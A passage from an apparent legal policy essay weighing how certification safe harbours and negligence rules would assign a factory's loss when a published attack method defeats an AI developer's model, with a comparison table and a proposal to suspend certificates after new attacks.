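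In one version, the developer read about the method in March, could have blocked it within a week and did nothing. A jury there would add $40 million in punitive damages if the law allowed it. In the other, the developer started work at once, but no reasonable step would have stopped the attack in time.

| Effect of the January pass | The developer did nothing | The developer did all it reasonably could |
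|---|---|---|
| None | Developer pays $60 million | Factory bears the $20 million loss |
| Evidence of care | Developer probably pays $60 million | Factory bears the loss |
| Presumption of care, as in California's 2025 bill | Developer probably pays $60 million | Factory bears the loss |
| Presumption against liability, as in Ohio's bill | Uncertain | Factory bears the loss |
| No punitive damages | Developer pays $20 million | Factory bears the loss |
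| Full immunity | Factory bears the loss | Factory bears the loss |

The right-hand column never changes because negligence law does not make a careful developer pay. Under strict liability with no safe harbour, the developer would pay the $20 million in both versions.

In the left-hand column, the January pass is weak evidence because the factory is complaining about what the developer did in March. California's presumption would probably fail for the same reason once the factory produced the researchers' paper and the developer's internal messages.

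Ohio's rule is harder to apply. If the verifier ordered the developer to block the method and the developer ignored the order, the factory should win. If the verifier did nothing, the factory could argue that the developer failed to disclose a new risk. The developer would reply that the method was already public, so telling the verifier would have changed nothing. The factory could then argue only that the developer's inaction was reckless, and it would need clear and convincing evidence of that. A developer that was merely slow would probably keep its protection.

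A better rule would suspend the certificate when someone publishes a credible new attack relevant to the risk it covers, and restore it once the model passes a new test. The factory could then bring an ordinary negligence claim in April. Developers would object that their certificates would rarely be valid, because people publish attacks on popular models all the time. That is true, but such frequent attacks are a reason to doubt that a January hacking test can justify much protection.

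A certificate makes more sense for a system whose tests stay valid for longer, such as the airline's booking agent. Like the safe harbours that Aguirre favours, it would reward developers for restricting what their systems can do. Those restrictions are easier to check than whether a general-purpose model will resist every new attack.
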